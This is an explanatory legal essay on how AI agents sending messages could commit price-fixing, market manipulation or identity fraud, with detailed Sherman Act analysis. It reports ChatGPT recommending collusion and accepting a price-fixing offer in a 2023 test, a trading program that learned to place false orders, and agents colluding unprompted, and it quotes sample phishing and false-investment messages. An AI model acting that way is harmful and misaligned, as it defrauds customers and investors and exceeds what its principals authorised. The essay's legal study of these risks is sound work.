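# Offences an AI agent could commit by writing messages: price-fixing, market manipulation and identity fraud

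## How a message can be an offence

Price-fixing, market manipulation and identity fraud are offences that a person can commit almost entirely by communicating. Offenders have used letters, telephone calls and internet forums for the purpose. AI agents, programs built on language models that can send email, post online or hold a conversation, can produce the same kinds of message, sometimes when no human chose the words. Three invented examples:

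- To the sales manager of a rival manufacturer: "We are going to $40 a unit on Monday. Will you do the same?"
- On a forum for small investors: "Halden Pharma's heart drug has just won approval." The drug has won no approval, and the owner of the account holds Halden shares.
- To a bank's customer: "This is your bank's security team. Please reply with your date of birth so we can unlock your account." The sender has nothing to do with the bank.

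The price proposal asks competitors to agree on what they will charge. Such an agreement is a crime under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, even though the proposal contains no lie. The Halden post is a false statement that may lead people to overpay for the shares, and a shareholder who posts it knowing it is false commits securities fraud. The bank message asks for a date of birth, which is not wrong in itself. It is wrong here because the sender uses a pretext, meaning a false identity or story that makes the request look legitimate, and because of how the sender plans to use the answer, which the identity theft statutes cover. Getting information by deceiving a person, rather than by breaking into a system, is called social engineering.

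All three sentences are harmless in other contexts. A parent company can write the first to a subsidiary it wholly owns, Halden's press office can announce a real approval, and a bank can run a real security check. A filter that read only the wording could not tell the lawful versions from the unlawful ones.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model given a goal and tools, such as email or a trading account, that takes many steps without needing approval for each one. The person or company it acts for is its principal. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set four conditions for the thirty products it catalogued: the system had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change things outside the conversation, and cope with loosely worded instructions.

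Software connects the model to its tools. It passes the model the goal and a list of the tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and gives the details needed to use it, such as the address, subject line and body of an email. The software sends the email and passes any reply back to the model, which then writes its next step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the tools and this connecting software "scaffolding".

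The model still only writes text, but that text can now go directly to a tool. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that text-only systems could already do harm, for example by defaming someone, but that a human had to read the output and act on it. A person had to send a chatbot's draft message to a rival, whereas a model with an email tool can send the message itself.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists three tools released within a few months of each other: a model from Anthropic that could operate a computer (October 2024), a framework from the payments company Stripe for transactions by AI agents (November 2024) and OpenAI's Operator, which ordered groceries and booked flights through a web browser (January 2025). In Kolt's example, a user might ask an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. That instruction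 doesn't mention a rival, a share or a bank customer, but it doesn't rule anything out either, so an agent following it could find a use for any of the three messages above.

People watch some agents more closely than others. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found six business products whose agents could start work when an event such as a new email occurred, with no human involved while the task ran. Some products did stop for approval, but the Index's examples are file edits, commands, logins and payments, not the wording of an email. For 21 of the thirty products, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. A sales manager who received the price proposal might have no way of knowing that nobody at the rival firm had written it.

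Lawyers use "agent" in an older sense, to mean a person who agrees to act for someone else under that person's control. Riedl and Desai note that human agents who misbehave can face damages and even criminal penalties. Software makes no such agreement, and a court cannot punish it.

### The parts of an offence

Criminal codes break an offence into parts, each of which a prosecutor must prove. *Elements of an offense*, a section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, lists conduct, attendant circumstances and results of conduct. Lawyers add a mental state, often called *mens rea*, which is what a person must know, intend or recklessly disregard for the act to be an offence.

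Conduct can be hard to establish when an AI agent sends the message. The *Model Penal Code*, a template many US states drew on for their own codes, defines an act as "a bodily movement whether voluntary or involuntary". Software that sends an email makes no bodily movement. The nearest one was made by the person who started the agent, perhaps weeks earlier and for a different purpose. The code also counts a corporation as a person where relevant, though a corporation has no body either. In both cases the law needs attribution, which means treating an agent's act or knowledge as that of a person or company.

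The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* sorts the mental states in federal criminal law into two loose groups. One covers awareness or purpose, under words such as intent, knowledge and willfulness. The other concerns risk. A reckless person sees a substantial risk of harm and disregards it, while a negligent person fails to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. A few offences, called strict liability offences, require no mental state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law*, these generally involve things like explosives and toxic substances, whose dangers should lead people to expect regulation. A criminal conviction for price-fixing, securities fraud or identity theft, by contrast, depends on somebody's state of mind.

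Circumstances are facts that must be true when the conduct takes place, such as that the recipient is a competitor or that the sender is not the bank. Not every crime requires a bad result, but when a crime does, the prosecution must also prove causation and harm, according to *The Elements of a Crime*, a Saylor Academy textbook chapter.

Many offences by message are therefore complete very early. If a rival says yes to a proposed price of $40, the agreement exists before any customer has paid it. Extortion can be complete even sooner. Dixon's *Speech Integral to Criminal Conduct* describes a 2022 North Carolina appeal in which the court treated the crime as complete once the defendant had spoken threatening words with the intent to obtain something of value.

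The law also punishes some people who have not completed an offence. Attempt covers those who try and fail, as when the bank's customer grows suspicious and never replies. Conspiracy covers those who agree to commit a crime, and solicitation covers those who ask someone else to commit one. *Freedom of Speech and Criminal Solicitation* summarises the Supreme Court's definition of solicitation in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) as the intentional encouragement of a specific unlawful act. Whether merely asking is punishable depends on the offence and the jurisdiction, and the answer is not simple for price-fixing. A single use of an AI agent's email tool can complete an offence before anyone opens the log.

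### Criminal, civil and regulatory liability

Strictly, an "offence" is a crime. The state prosecutes it, must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and can ask for a prison sentence. In a civil case, an injured party sues, usually for money, and has to show only that its account is more likely than not. In a regulatory case, an agency such as the Securities and Exchange Commission in the United States can seek penalties and orders to stop. One message can lead to all three kinds of case. Prosecutors could charge the shareholder over the Halden post, the Commission could bring its own case, and investors who bought at the inflated price could sue.

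Penalties vary by place as well as by offence. The European Commission fines companies for price-fixing in administrative proceedings and does not send anyone to prison, while the United States and the United Kingdom can prosecute individuals.

Some harmful conduct falls under none of the three. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) distinguishes between machine behaviour that is criminal, behaviour that is unlawful in the wider sense, such as a breach of contract or of a privacy rule, and behaviour that is merely deviant. His example of deviance is two AI agents that distort prices in an online marketplace without doing anything explicitly illegal. The distinction is useful because an experiment can show that AI systems keep prices high without showing whether a human who did the same would have broken the law.

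### Why free speech is no defence

A forum post can be a crime in the United States, even though the First Amendment to the Constitution protects a great deal of unpleasant and untrue speech. Dixon quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Hansen* that "speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no social value". A robber's demand for a phone, for example, is part of the robbery. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, cites *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) for the rule that the Constitution does not protect words that form an integral part of a crime. The rule grew out of that case, which concerned competition. A union of ice sellers picketed a wholesaler to make it stop supplying non-union sellers, and cutting them off would have broken Missouri's law on restraint of trade.

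The First Amendment protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the defendant had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, apparently to win respect, and the Supreme Court struck down the statute that made the claim a crime. Congress rewrote the statute the next year to require an intent to obtain some tangible benefit. The Halden post is not protected, because the shareholder lies to profit from other people's trades. Arguing in the abstract that price-fixing laws are foolish is protected.

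Dixon calls the exception confusing and arguably ill-defined, and cites a North Carolina judge who would require the words to be integral to some conduct other than speech. Price-fixing, securities fraud and identity theft should pass even that test, since each message concerns something outside itself, whether a price, a trade or an account. Intent is harder to establish. Dixon expects many convictions to depend on whether the state can show the speaker's wrongful purpose, and with an AI agent it may be unclear who the speaker is.

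### The survey behind the grouping

Price-fixing, market manipulation and identity fraud have little in common in law. The idea of grouping them as things AI might do comes from *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a literature survey by King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019). It appeared online in February 2019 and in a journal issue the following year. In October 2017 the researchers searched five academic databases. A general search for AI and crime returned mostly papers on catching criminals, so they searched for each subject heading in *Archbold*, the standard practitioners' book on English criminal law. They kept threats that had occurred or were likely with existing technology, in which AI was an essential factor, and that were crimes under domestic law.

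The survey took the first fifty Google Scholar hits in every area. Its other searches produced only seven papers on commerce and financial markets and six on theft and fraud. Searches under nine headings, including conspiracy, found nothing significant. The survey is better evidence of what worried scholars in 2017 than of what AI systems were doing.

King and colleagues put price-fixing and market manipulation under "Commerce, Financial Markets, and Insolvency". The price-fixing they had in mind was tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by watching and answering each other's prices, without communicating or agreeing. It can arise between pricing programs that can follow a rival's price list but can't write to its sales manager. When two firms' programs instantly match each other's price cuts, neither firm gains by cutting, so prices stay high.

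In a 2016 simulation, a trading program learned to manipulate the market by trial and error. It placed false orders, found that this was profitable, and kept doing it. One forecast is that trading agents able to post on social media might learn to talk up a share and then sell it, a scheme that someone watching only the market or only social media would miss.

The survey covered personation, the old legal word for pretending to be someone else, under "Theft and Fraud, and Forgery and Personation". It described a process in two stages. Bots first collect personal details by befriending people online or sending tailored phishing messages. Criminals then use the details, perhaps with a cloned voice, to pass as the victim at a bank.

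Four concerns recur across these areas. Emergence means that an agent behaves in more elaborate ways than its design suggested, as the trading program did. Liability is the worry that software may commit the act while a human, or nobody, has the guilty mind. *‘Hard AI Crime’* uses its title phrase for cases in which no human is criminally responsible under present rules. Monitoring covers the difficulty of tracing an act back to a person, keeping up with machine speed, and following conduct from one system to another. Psychology refers to people's readiness to trust and confide in programs. The survey links commerce to three of the four concerns, more than any other area, and fraud to only one.

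More evidence now supports two of the forecasts. For collusion, Campedelli cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which interacting AI agents behaved in deviant or unlawful ways that nobody intended, along with real scandals over pricing algorithms. The evidence on social engineering has changed more. King and colleagues called it plausible but lacking in real-world evidence, and doubted that the conversational AI of the day could manipulate one person for long. Bengio and colleagues report documented cases in which executives sent millions to fraudsters who used cloned voices or faked video. They also cite a study in which people who had talked for five minutes with GPT-4o, now an old model, took its text for a human's 77% of the time. There are still no reliable figures on how often such fraud happens, and in these cases a human criminal used AI as a tool, rather than an agent starting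 a fraud unprompted. The evidence on market manipulation has changed less, and Campedelli's example in 2025 was the same 2016 simulation.

| Family | Who is addressed | What is false or forbidden in the message | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing | A competitor | The proposal to set prices together; every word may be true | Customers who pay the higher price |
| Market manipulation | Investors, and trading programs that read posts | A misleading claim about an asset's price, the demand for it or the facts behind it | People who trade at the distorted price |
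| Identity fraud | A customer, an employee or another machine | The sender's identity or the reason for asking | The person whose details or money the sender obtains, and often a bank |

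## A machine emails a rival and the rival agrees to raise prices

Price-fixing cases normally involve a person on each side, but *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?* (Asil and Wollmann, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a language model replaces one of them. Firms A and B compete directly, and each sets its price to earn as much as it can. A's manager hands pricing over to a language model, called the Machine, which can also send email. Perhaps without that manager's knowledge, the Machine emails B's manager, "Raise your prices 20% tomorrow, and I will raise mine," and B's manager agrees.

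If A's manager had written that email, both firms would face fines and both managers could go to prison. Asil and Wollmann argue that there is still a crime when the Machine writes the email, and that both firms and B's manager could be guilty of it. To support this, they have to show that a machine can agree to something and have criminal intent.

### Why the email matters

An invented example shows what the email is worth. Suppose each firm makes a unit for $40 and sells it for $50, and a 20% rise would take the price to $60. When both firms charge $50, each sells 1,000 units a month. When both charge $60, some customers stop buying and each firm sells 800. If only one firm charges $60, nearly all customers buy from the other, which sells 1,800 units while the more expensive firm sells 100.

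| Monthly profit (invented) | B charges $50 | B charges $60 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $50 | Both low: A earns $10,000, B earns $10,000 | A undercuts: A earns $18,000, B earns $2,000 |
| A charges $60 | B undercuts: A earns $2,000, B earns $18,000 | Both high: A earns $16,000, B earns $16,000 |

In any single month, a firm earns more by charging $50, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore stay at $50 and earn $10,000 each, although both would prefer the $16,000 each would earn if they both charged $60. Customers benefit from the lower price, because at $60 they would buy 400 fewer units and pay $16,000 more for the 1,600 they still bought.

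The firms meet again every month, however, so B has a reason to consider going first. Suppose B raises its price alone and loses $8,000 while it waits a month to see what A does. If A then follows, B earns an extra $6,000 in each of the remaining eleven months of the year, or $66,000. The gamble is worth taking if B's manager puts the chance of A following at better than about one in eight. After years of price wars, the manager may think it much lower. An email offering to match the rise increases that estimate. It also settles the amount and the date, and setting the date for "tomorrow" cuts the wait from a month to a day.

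No court would enforce the promise, and A could break it. Undercutting B would earn A an extra $2,000 in the first month, but B would then go back to $50, and A would lose $6,000 a month after that. A therefore does better to keep the promise as long as it expects B to notice and respond. Real cartels are less stable. Asil and Wollmann cite the economist George Stigler, who named cheating and the entry of new firms as the main threats to them.

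### What ChatGPT recommended in July 2023

Asil and Wollmann wanted to show that a model might really choose this strategy, so they asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Their prompt told it to act as "PricingGPT", a system built to maximise a company's profits, and to assume that it could use the internet and send emails. It also told ChatGPT to think in terms of a duopoly, a market with two sellers. When they asked for one strategy, ChatGPT recommended the "Collusive Pricing Strategy", which it then described as a cooperative, often secret agreement between competitors.

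In a second test, the researchers played the rival's manager. They told ChatGPT to assume that both firms would gain from a 20% price rise and promised to match one. When they asked for a yes or no, ChatGPT agreed.

This is weak evidence, as the paper's footnotes show. The quoted recommendation comes from one session, and the same prompt sometimes produced a different reply. In one run of the second test, ChatGPT answered that it had no authority to accept or reject offers. In another, it suggested that the companies negotiate a strategy that avoided price wars "without violating any antitrust laws". The paper doesn't report how often each kind of answer came up. The prompts also account for much of the result, since they described a duopoly and, in the second test, stated that both sides would profit. ChatGPT sent no email, and in the second test it accepted an offer, whereas the Machine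 in the hypothetical makes one.

The exchange is therefore mainly of historical interest. It showed that a popular 2023 chatbot could go from "maximise profit" to "collude" in one step and write a sentence that reads as acceptance. Later experiments, in which agents had competitors to write to, are better evidence of what such systems do.

### The elements of Section 1

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts read all three terms to mean an agreement. A civil case requires proof of four elements, and a criminal case requires a fifth.

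A conspiracy requires two separate actors. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "independent centers of decision making", which rules out a conspiracy between a company and its wholly owned subsidiary or its own employee. By the same reasoning, A cannot conspire with its own Machine. The two separate actors in the hypothetical are A and B.

Those actors must agree. The usual authority is *American Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1946), in which the Court required a "meeting of minds", a "common design and understanding" or a "unity of purpose". The firms need no formal contract, and a jury can find an agreement in a course of dealing as well as in an exchange of words. If B's manager had ignored the email, there would have been no agreement, and other rules would apply.

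Asil and Wollmann argue that the Machine and B's manager share a unity of purpose. The Machine pursues A's profit because A's manager told it to, and B's manager pursues B's. They say these aims become "perfectly" aligned once both sides see that they can raise their joint profit. "Perfectly" seems too strong, because the table above shows that each firm would earn most by cheating the other. But that is true of any cartel, and courts do not require conspirators to be loyal. The standard antitrust treatise, by Areeda and Hovenkamp, treats outward signs of assent as enough for an agreement, even from a party who secretly intends not to perform.

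The agreement must restrain trade, and this one does, because prices rise and the firms sell less. Section 1, read literally, would outlaw ordinary business contracts, all of which limit somebody's freedom to trade, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. For most agreements, they apply the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But price-fixing between competitors is illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn it without this weighing. Since *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), defendants have not been able to argue that the fixed prices were fair or that competition had become ruinous.

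For a crime, the government must prove intent as well. *United States v. U.S. Gypsum Co.* (1978) set the standard at "action undertaken with knowledge of its probable consequences", where the action has the necessary anticompetitive effects. Prosecutors need not show that the defendant wanted those effects or meant to break the law. A lawyer's approval does not help the defendant either, according to *Old Crime, New Code* (Glad, 2026), a speech by the official who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice. But the Court in *Gypsum* said that recklessness and negligence are not enough, so a manager who should have realised that a pricing model might write to a rival, but did not, lacks the required intent.

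A company can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. Under the Alternative Fines Act, the maximum fine can rise to twice what the conspirators gained or twice what the victims lost, if either amount is over $100 million. The government can also bar a company from bidding for federal contracts, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

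### Whether a machine can agree

B's manager said yes to the proposal in the email. But if a machine cannot agree, and nobody at A knew of the email, the manager may have agreed with no one. The manager could then escape a Section 1 charge, despite understanding exactly what was going on, because a machine sent the email. Asil and Wollmann offer four arguments against that outcome.

In *American Tobacco* the Supreme Court said that the law condemns the result of a combination and not its form. Customers who pay $60 after an email are equally worse off whether a person or a program wrote it. But Section 1 requires an agreement, and the harm to customers cannot prove one. Two firms that reach $60 by silently watching each other do the same harm and, as explained below, commit no offence under Section 1 because they have not agreed.

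The policy argument is that a firm could otherwise fix prices with impunity by having software do it and never reading the messages it sends. That incentive is a good reason for Congress to legislate but a weaker reason for a court to convict, since judges are supposed to resolve genuine doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The loophole is also narrower than it looks, because a manager who installs the Machine in order to collude has a guilty mind. According to Glad, using "someone or something" to carry out a scheme makes no difference.

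A third argument comes from Alan Turing, who pointed out in 1950 that we credit other people with thought because of what they say and do, and asked why machines should have to meet a stricter standard. Courts infer human agreements from an offer, an acceptance and the authority to act on them. The Machine's email supplies the same signs, and B's manager could reasonably take its author for a person. The email is good evidence about B but weaker evidence about A, because a court reading a person's emails already assumes that people can reach understandings and only has to decide whether these people did, while the Machine's ability to reach one is in dispute. The 2023 replies illustrate the problem. If a sales manager accepted an offer in one conversation and disclaimed all authority in the next, a lawyer would ask which statement was sincere, but it isn't clear that this question has an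 answer for ChatGPT.

The last argument draws on contract law. When a person buys from a website, no human on the seller's side agrees to the individual sale. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that forty-nine states have adopted, addressed this by allowing an "electronic agent" to form a contract with a person even if nobody reviewed the program's actions. Asil and Wollmann suggest that courts could treat price-fixing the same way.

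A sceptical prosecutor might say that this is a good point put the wrong way. The Act's drafters called the electronic agent a tool of whoever uses it, and wrote that the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". On that view, Firm A makes the agreement through the Machine, just as a shop agrees to sell a shirt through its website. A prosecutor would then have two real parties and no need to prove anything about the software's mental state. But a shop that opens a website wants its sales to bind it, whereas A's manager may never have wanted a deal with B. The Act also settles only whether a contract is enforceable, not whether anyone has committed a felony.

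The phrase "meeting of minds" is a problem for all four arguments because it presupposes that there are minds to meet. The economist Joseph Harrington relied on it when he concluded that pricing programs which learn to keep prices high fall outside Section 1. He gave two further reasons: the managers had adopted their programs independently, and the programs had not communicated. An email between the programs would answer the point about communication, but not the objection that they have no minds.

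One reply is that *American Tobacco* joined its phrases with "or", so a "common design and understanding" might be enough without a meeting of minds, although "understanding" is hardly easier to apply to a machine. Another is that corporations have no minds either, yet they make agreements every day. But courts find a corporation's mind in its employees, and no employee is involved in this hypothetical.

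The current authorities leave the point open. Glad accepts that Section 1 requires a meeting of the minds. He mentions Asil and Wollmann's paper in his footnotes as an example of serious thinking about the problem, but doesn't adopt its conclusion. The law professor Herbert Hovenkamp says in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* (2026) that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. He also observes that the Act "does not specify who must do the agreeing", which seems to support Asil and Wollmann, but he was referring to software vendors who manage a cartel without selling in the market. In the hypothetical, a human at B agreed to fix prices, while the human at A agreed only to use a pricing model.

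### Whether a machine can intend

*Gypsum* requires knowledge of probable consequences, so Asil and Wollmann asked ChatGPT how collusion would affect prices and consumers. It answered that prices would rise and consumers would suffer. When asked whether collusion was wrong, it said that most jurisdictions consider it illegal and unethical. Asil and Wollmann conclude that the model knew what it was doing. These correct answers are some evidence of knowledge, but ChatGPT gave them in reply to separate questions, and a court would want to know what role, if any, the information played when the Machine wrote its email.

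They first reply to the objection that software cannot have a guilty mind by arguing that the Sherman Act sets a low bar. It requires only general intent, meaning that the defendant intended the act, and not a specific purpose to cause harm. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld a company's conviction although no employee had been convicted, and held that an employee's acquittal would not have mattered. But some person must still have had the required intent. The evidence in *Hilton* included what an employee had said and done, and a case in which no employee was convicted is different from one in which no person knew.

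Their second reply relies on collective knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a clerk handled several cheques for one customer, each under $10,000 but together above that limit, so the bank had to report them. Another employee knew the reporting rule but not about the cheques. The court combined what the two knew and found that the bank had known enough to be guilty, while acquitting the employees. At firm A, one person may know that the model sets prices and another that it has an email account, but nobody knows about the message to B. Combining the employees' knowledge therefore can't supply that fact, unless the court also counts the Machine's own "knowledge", which is what has to be proved. Asil and Wollmann also note decisions from other appeals courts that go against the doctrine.

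Their third reply compares the Machine to a psychopath. Criminal law does not excuse psychopaths as insane, because they know that society condemns what they do, even though the rule means nothing to them. On this account, ChatGPT can likewise state the rule and recognise that its own strategy breaks it. The comparison answers the objection that a wrongdoer must care about right and wrong, but it does little to show that ChatGPT has a guilty mind. Insanity is a defence for people who would otherwise be guilty, and falling outside it does not prove a guilty mind, since an object with no mind falls outside it too. Psychopaths may lack empathy, but they are conscious people with beliefs and plans, and nobody has to argue for that by analogy, as one must for ChatGPT.

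Glad instead locates intent in a person's decision to feed the system and rely on it, so that it depends on what that person knew and did. That rule works if A's manager asked for collusion, or read the Machine's emails and left it running. It offers little against a manager who gave an innocent instruction and knew nothing more. Peterson and Nolette, in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, expect prosecutors and courts to struggle with such cases, and they urge legislatures and enforcement agencies to address the problem in advance.

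Asil and Wollmann argue that the firm can be liable even if A's manager is not guilty, through *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes an employer answer for what its agents do in its business. The rule attributes an agent's guilt to the employer, so a criminal conviction requires a guilty agent. The problem is much smaller in a civil case, because intent is not an element. Customers suing for triple damages would have to prove the agreement but not the Machine's state of mind.

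### When both correspondents are machines

Now suppose B has also handed its pricing to a model, which reads A's email and accepts. Nobody at either company sees the exchange, so the one individual whose guilt looked certain is no longer involved.

Under Asil and Wollmann's reasoning, both firms would still be liable, but there would be no one to imprison. The contract analogy also still holds, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act expressly allows two electronic agents to form a contract that no individual knew about. Harrington's point about missing communication no longer applies, but his point about missing minds now applies to both parties. Hovenkamp's test looks hardest to meet, because the humans at each firm only put their own software to work. A reader commenting on his essay asked "Is that reachable?" about this very case, in which companies tell their agents to maximise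 profit, the agents talk, and prices rise.

Glad has also asked what changes when a conspirator sends an AI agent to coordinate with co-conspirators, or "perhaps even their co-conspirators' agents". This is an easier case because, if there are co-conspirators, people have already conspired and are using the agents much as they would use a telephone. Where no people have conspired, his approach would focus on what people learned afterwards. For example, a manager who opens the log in the second week, finds the exchange and keeps the new price has made a human decision.

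The exchange would probably be logged. Glad expects automated collusion to leave more evidence than collusion without software, because software records queries, bids and changes of settings. An exchange between two machines might therefore be easier to prove than a telephone call between two executives, though it might be harder to hold anyone responsible for it.

### The same prices without the email

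Without the email, both firms can still end up at $60 through tacit collusion, with A raising its price and B following. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Customers pay the same price either way, but the agreement made by email is a felony under Section 1, which does not forbid tacit collusion.

The law draws this distinction for practical reasons. A firm with one competitor can't avoid noticing what that competitor charges, and a judge could not sensibly order it to ignore those prices when setting its own. Matching prices are also ambiguous evidence. They may come from an agreement, but they could equally come from a rise in costs or from two managers independently making the same sensible guess. The email is important because communication between rivals helps to resolve this ambiguity. Other proof is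 possible, and Hovenkamp explains that courts can treat an exchange of information between rivals as a "plus factor" supporting other evidence of price-fixing.

Pricing software makes this compromise harder to sustain. In the example above, B lost $8,000 by raising its price a month before A. If A's software matched the rise within ten minutes, and sales were spread evenly over the month, going first would cost B about $2. With so little to lose, B hardly needs a promise that A will follow. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind tolerating traditional tacit collusion do not hold for algorithms, and that antitrust law can reach algorithmic tacit collusion. May (2026), in *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws' reach, Utah enforcer says*, reports a less confident view from Matthew Michaloski, an assistant attorney general in Utah, that fully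 autonomous tacit collusion would be "a tricky one" under the Sherman Act and its state equivalents.

The Federal Trade Commission has tried a different statute, the FTC Act. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the Commission alleged in *FTC v. Amazon.com* that Amazon's algorithm raised prices where it predicted that other retailers would follow, and that this was an unfair method of competition. Amazon replied that the FTC Act, like the Sherman Act, requires an agreement.

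### Shared software and California's AB 325

Many of the cases now in court fall between competitors emailing each other and competitors not communicating at all. Competing firms subscribe to the same pricing software, give it their private data, and receive recommended prices. The software company is the hub of a wheel and the subscribers are its spokes. A price-fixing conspiracy among the subscribers also requires a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves. Glad says that the cases depend on whether such an agreement exists.

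RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, settled a civil case with the Justice Department in November 2025. It accepted a monitor and agreed to use only rental data at least twelve months old. A court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing claim over similar software to go ahead in 2024, while courts in Nevada and New Jersey dismissed claims by hotel guests, mainly because the guests had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* (2026) states that the Department has not yet brought a criminal case involving an algorithmic pricing tool. However, A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* (2026) cites the 2015 plea agreement in *United States v. Topkins*, a criminal case about online poster sellers who agreed on prices among themselves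 and used software to apply them.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), or AB 325, amended the state's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, to cover pricing algorithms from 1 January 2026. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which means any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans using or distributing one while coercing another person to adopt the price it recommends.

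The bill also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. Plaintiffs in federal court generally have to plead facts that rule out independent action by the defendants, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). A Cartwright Act complaint now only has to make a conspiracy plausible. This could matter a great deal when machines write the messages, because customers who notice a price rise will rarely have seen the email behind it, and they can't demand the logs until their case gets past the first stage.

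Lawyers disagree about how much else is new. An early version of the bill would have banned algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, even without a conspiracy, but Morgan Lewis notes that legislators dropped that ban. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) says the final text probably forbids little that was lawful before, since it still requires conspiracy or coercion. Hovenkamp, however, thinks the coercion rule would reverse the result in the Nevada hotel case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. But by his own account the hotels were free to reject the recommended prices, so it is hard to see who coerced them.

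One of the first suits to invoke California's new algorithmic pricing law began on 22 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that drivers accuse petrol station companies including Marathon and Circle K of coordinating prices through software called Kalibrate, which allegedly warned stations that undercutting would set off a "downward spiral". ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs rely only on the Cartwright Act and not the Sherman Act.

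AB 325 would probably not cover the Machine. Only A uses it, and businesses with their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected", according to a legislative analysis quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. It is less clear whether the law would apply if A and B rented the same language model from the same supplier and each fed it the other's prices. The definition covers "any methodology" that two or more persons use, which could include a general-purpose model, but the plaintiffs would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

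## A price-fixing proposal that nobody accepts

If B's manager had turned down the Machine's offer, neither firm would have broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because there would have been no agreement. Section 1 doesn't punish attempts. But US authorities have used Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the FTC Act and the wire fraud statute against people who made such offers. An email that an AI agent wrote on its own initiative fits some of these laws much better than others.

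### The American Airlines call

The Machine's email closely follows what an airline president said in a phone call, which Asil and Wollmann cite in their first footnote. In February 1982, American Airlines and Braniff both had hubs at Dallas-Fort Worth airport and were undercutting each other's fares. American's president, Robert Crandall, complained about this to Braniff's president, Howard Putnam, who asked whether Crandall had a suggestion. According to the transcript in the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1983), Crandall answered, "Raise your goddamn fares twenty percent. I'll raise mine the next morning." Putnam said they couldn't talk about pricing. He didn't change Braniff's fares, and he gave the government a tape of the call.

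The Justice Department asked for an injunction under Section 2, which forbids monopolising a market or attempting to. A district court dismissed the case because nobody had agreed to anything and because, in its view, asking someone to commit a crime was not an attempt. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *United States of America v. American Airlines, Inc* (1984).

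Attempted monopolisation requires a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. The court reasoned that if Putnam had said yes, the two airlines would have gained joint monopoly power immediately, completing the full offence of monopolisation before any fare went up. Crandall's proposal was therefore as close as he could get to that offence by himself. The court called attempted monopolisation a "highly verbal crime". The cases American relied on, in which courts had refused to treat a request as an attempt, concerned crimes such as murder, where somebody still has to do something physical after agreeing.

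Putnam's refusal didn't help Crandall, because courts judge the probability of success at the time of the act, not with hindsight. It would not have mattered if Putnam had never intended to agree. The court also thought that American's reading of the law would encourage executives to propose cartels, since they would risk nothing if the rival said no.

The ruling decided only that the government's allegations, if true, amounted to an attempt. The case never went to trial. Both sides consented to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (1985), which contained no admission. It barred American from discussing fares with other airlines for five years, with exceptions such as joint fares. Crandall accepted a similar two-year ban and had to write a note of every conversation about the industry with another airline's managers, normally within 48 hours. The government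 had asked the court to bar him for two years from any airline job with responsibility for pricing.

### Why market power keeps Section 2 narrow

The facts were unusually favourable to the government. American and Braniff together carried 76% of passengers boarding at Dallas-Fort Worth, and more than 90% of those flying non-stop between the airport and eight major cities. Other airlines couldn't easily move in, because regulators had restricted landings after the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike. Crandall and Putnam ran the two companies, so they could have carried out the plan. The Fifth Circuit described the call's potential as "uniquely consequential" and said that its ruling did not add an attempt offence to Section 1.

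Most competitors have less power than that. Suppose A and B each had 15% of their market and five other firms shared the rest. If A and B raised prices by 20%, customers could buy from the other five, so an offer from A to B would create little danger of a monopoly. If B accepted, the deal would still be illegal *per se* under Section 1. For firms of this size, whether A has committed a felony or has not broken the Sherman Act at all can depend on B's answer.

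The probability of success also depends on which tools the AI agent has. B would have more reason to believe an agent that sets A's prices than one that only answers customers' emails, because only the first can carry out its side of the agreement.

Intent is the larger obstacle, because Section 2 requires a purpose to monopolise, which is more than *Gypsum* required for criminal price-fixing. A manager who told an agent to improve profits and never imagined that it would write to B had no such purpose.

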